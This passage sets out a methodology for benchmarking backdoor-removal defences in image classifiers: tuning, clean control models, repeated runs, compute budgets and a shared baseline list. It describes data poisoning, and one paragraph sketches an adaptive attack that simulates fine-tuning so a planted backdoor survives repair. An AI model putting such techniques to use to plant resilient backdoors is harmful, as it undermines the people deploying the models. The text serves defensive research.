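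Tuning also needs a rule for choosing the best setting. Choosing by clean accuracy alone favours the mildest setting, which may leave the backdoor untouched, and a real defender can't measure attack success on the test victims. As a workable compromise, the researcher can plant a backdoor in a spare model, try ten settings of each defence on it, and keep the one that removes the backdoor with the smallest loss of accuracy. The researcher then uses that setting against all the other attacks. Abad and colleagues also recommend tuning on several datasets, so each dataset needs its own spare model.

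All defences should receive the same clean images, preferably ones the victim did not see in training. Given the error in Xu and colleagues' code, it is worth checking directly that none of these images came from the poisoned set.

The same defences also have to run on a model without a backdoor. BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so Xu and colleagues poisoned ten of the 50,000 images and used the resulting model as a control if attack success stayed below 5%. They call this control a never-poisoned twin because it shares the victim model's recipe and random seed but has almost no poisoned images. With the Blended attack, ten poisoned images raised attack success to 11–16%, so they poisoned only one.

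The control can change how much clean accuracy a defence appears to lose. On BadNets victims, fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 1.01 points and SAU lowered it by 1.39. On the twins, fine-tuning lowered it by 0.13 points and SAU by 2.70, about 20 times as much. The comparison on the twins matters more to someone who repairs every downloaded model as a precaution.

Testers can often reuse one set of clean models across several attacks if the training recipe is the same. Xu and colleagues estimated the error from using an independently trained clean model instead of the matching twin. The error averaged between 0.12 and 0.68 points for fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU. It was between 1.58 and 6.79 points for Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and ABL, so those methods need several clean models.

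### Repeated runs, running time and an adaptive attack

Abad and colleagues recommend repeating runs and reporting the average and the spread. If the results have a standard deviation of $s$ and follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval around the average of $n$ runs is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. The margin is about $2.5s$ with three runs, $1.2s$ with five and $0.7s$ with ten. Going from three runs to five therefore halves the uncertainty, while the next five runs reduce it by much less.

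The formula works better for clean accuracy than for attack success. If a backdoor survives intact in two runs and disappears in three, the average attack success is 40%, although no model has a rate near that. A paper should also report how many runs the repair worked in, such as three out of five.

The researcher should time every defence on the same hardware. A repair method's running time should be compared with the time needed to train the victim, because a repair that takes longer than training a new model is rarely worth using. Abad and colleagues suggest comparing it with the time taken without a defence, but that is zero for a repair method. The researcher should also time each defence on the clean control models, since some defences ran faster on clean models and others ran slower.

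The plan also needs an adaptive attack. If the new defence relies on fine-tuning, for instance, an attacker who controls training could repeatedly simulate the fine-tuning and adjust the weights so that the backdoor survives. Abad and colleagues want every paper to include an adaptive attack, though they note that one such test does not prove a defence effective. Designing the attack takes more human effort than computing, and a colleague who did not work on the defence would be a better choice for the job than its inventor, who has little incentive to break it. Adding Min and colleagues' retuning test takes little extra work.

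### How much computing does the test need?

Abad and colleagues tested four attacks at five poisoning rates, including zero, and Narcissus at three, for a total of 23 combinations. Across four networks and three datasets, these make 276 cases for each defence. The 13 defences that do more than detect backdoored models would need 3,588 runs. The team completed 2,798 experiments in more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. Running each experiment five times would take at least 850 days.

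The whole study used up a year's allocation of computing credits for two accounts on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer. The reported experiments used about 78% of those credits, and the rest went to preparation and mistakes.

Testing the new repair method raises a similar problem. Suppose the researcher compares it with five others, using five attacks, four poisoning rates, three networks, three datasets and five seeds. That means training 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 900 victim models and running all six methods on each, for a total of 5,400 repairs, without any tuning or controls. At an hour and a half per training run or repair, this would take more than a year.

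A smaller design starts from one standard setting and changes one thing at a time:

| Part of the test | Setting | Models to train | Defence runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18, five attacks at 5% poisoning, five seeds | 25 | 150 |
| Poisoning rate | BadNets and Blended at 1% and 10%, three seeds | 12 | 72 |
| Network | Vision transformer with BadNets, Blended and SIG, three seeds | 9 | 54 |
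| Large dataset | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-18, BadNets and Blended, three seeds | 6 | 36 |
| No attack | Clean models for all three settings, plus five with WaNet's recipe | 16 | 96 |
| Tuning | Ten settings per defence on one spare victim in each of the three settings | 3 | 180 |
| Adaptive attack | New defence only, five seeds | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 76 | 593 |

The 669 jobs would take about 41 days at the same average speed. That average is a poor guide to individual parts, though, because a run on CIFAR-10 takes much less computation than one on ImageNet-1K. Xu and colleagues' BackdoorBench experiments used only CIFAR images and took at least 328 hours on graphics cards, or about 14 days, even with up to 11 seeds. The 124 ImageNet jobs in the table would alone take 52 days if each ran for ten hours, the time limit in Abad and colleagues' main runs.

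Nearly half of those ImageNet jobs are for tuning. Removing them would make the comparison on ImageNet-1K almost worthless, because default settings failed most badly there. Trying four settings per defence instead of ten would take 36 fewer runs and still rule out the worst ones.

The smaller design can miss failures that occur only in particular combinations, such as WaNet on a vision transformer, but it covers each of the main reasons rankings have changed in earlier experiments. If a result looks surprising, the researcher can use the remaining computing time to test similar settings.

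### A shared list of baseline results

Finally, Abad and colleagues recommend a standard protocol, supported by a public list of baseline results that every paper would have to report. Researchers could then compare a new defence with existing ones without rerunning them all. In the plan above, 490 of the 593 defence runs are for the five competing methods. If the list also supplied the victims and clean models, the researcher would need 108 jobs instead of 669 and could finish them in less than a week at the average speed.

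BackdoorBench's leaderboard and downloadable victim models already offer much of this. But some of those victim models come from the three attacks whose learning rate never falls during training. Other papers that used them inherited this error without mentioning it, and a list that every paper had to use would spread such errors even further.

Maintaining the list would be the hardest part. Abad and colleagues accept that the list would take extra work and that researchers would first have to agree that they need it. They don't say who would pay for it. University groups write most of these toolkits, and adding another attack to a list brings them less credit than publishing a new method.

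A useful list of results would need to store every run with its seed, code version and clean images, include a control without an attack, and keep old results after corrections. A few victim models should stay private, as in TrojAI. Even then, each new defence would need to be tested against an adaptive attack designed for it.
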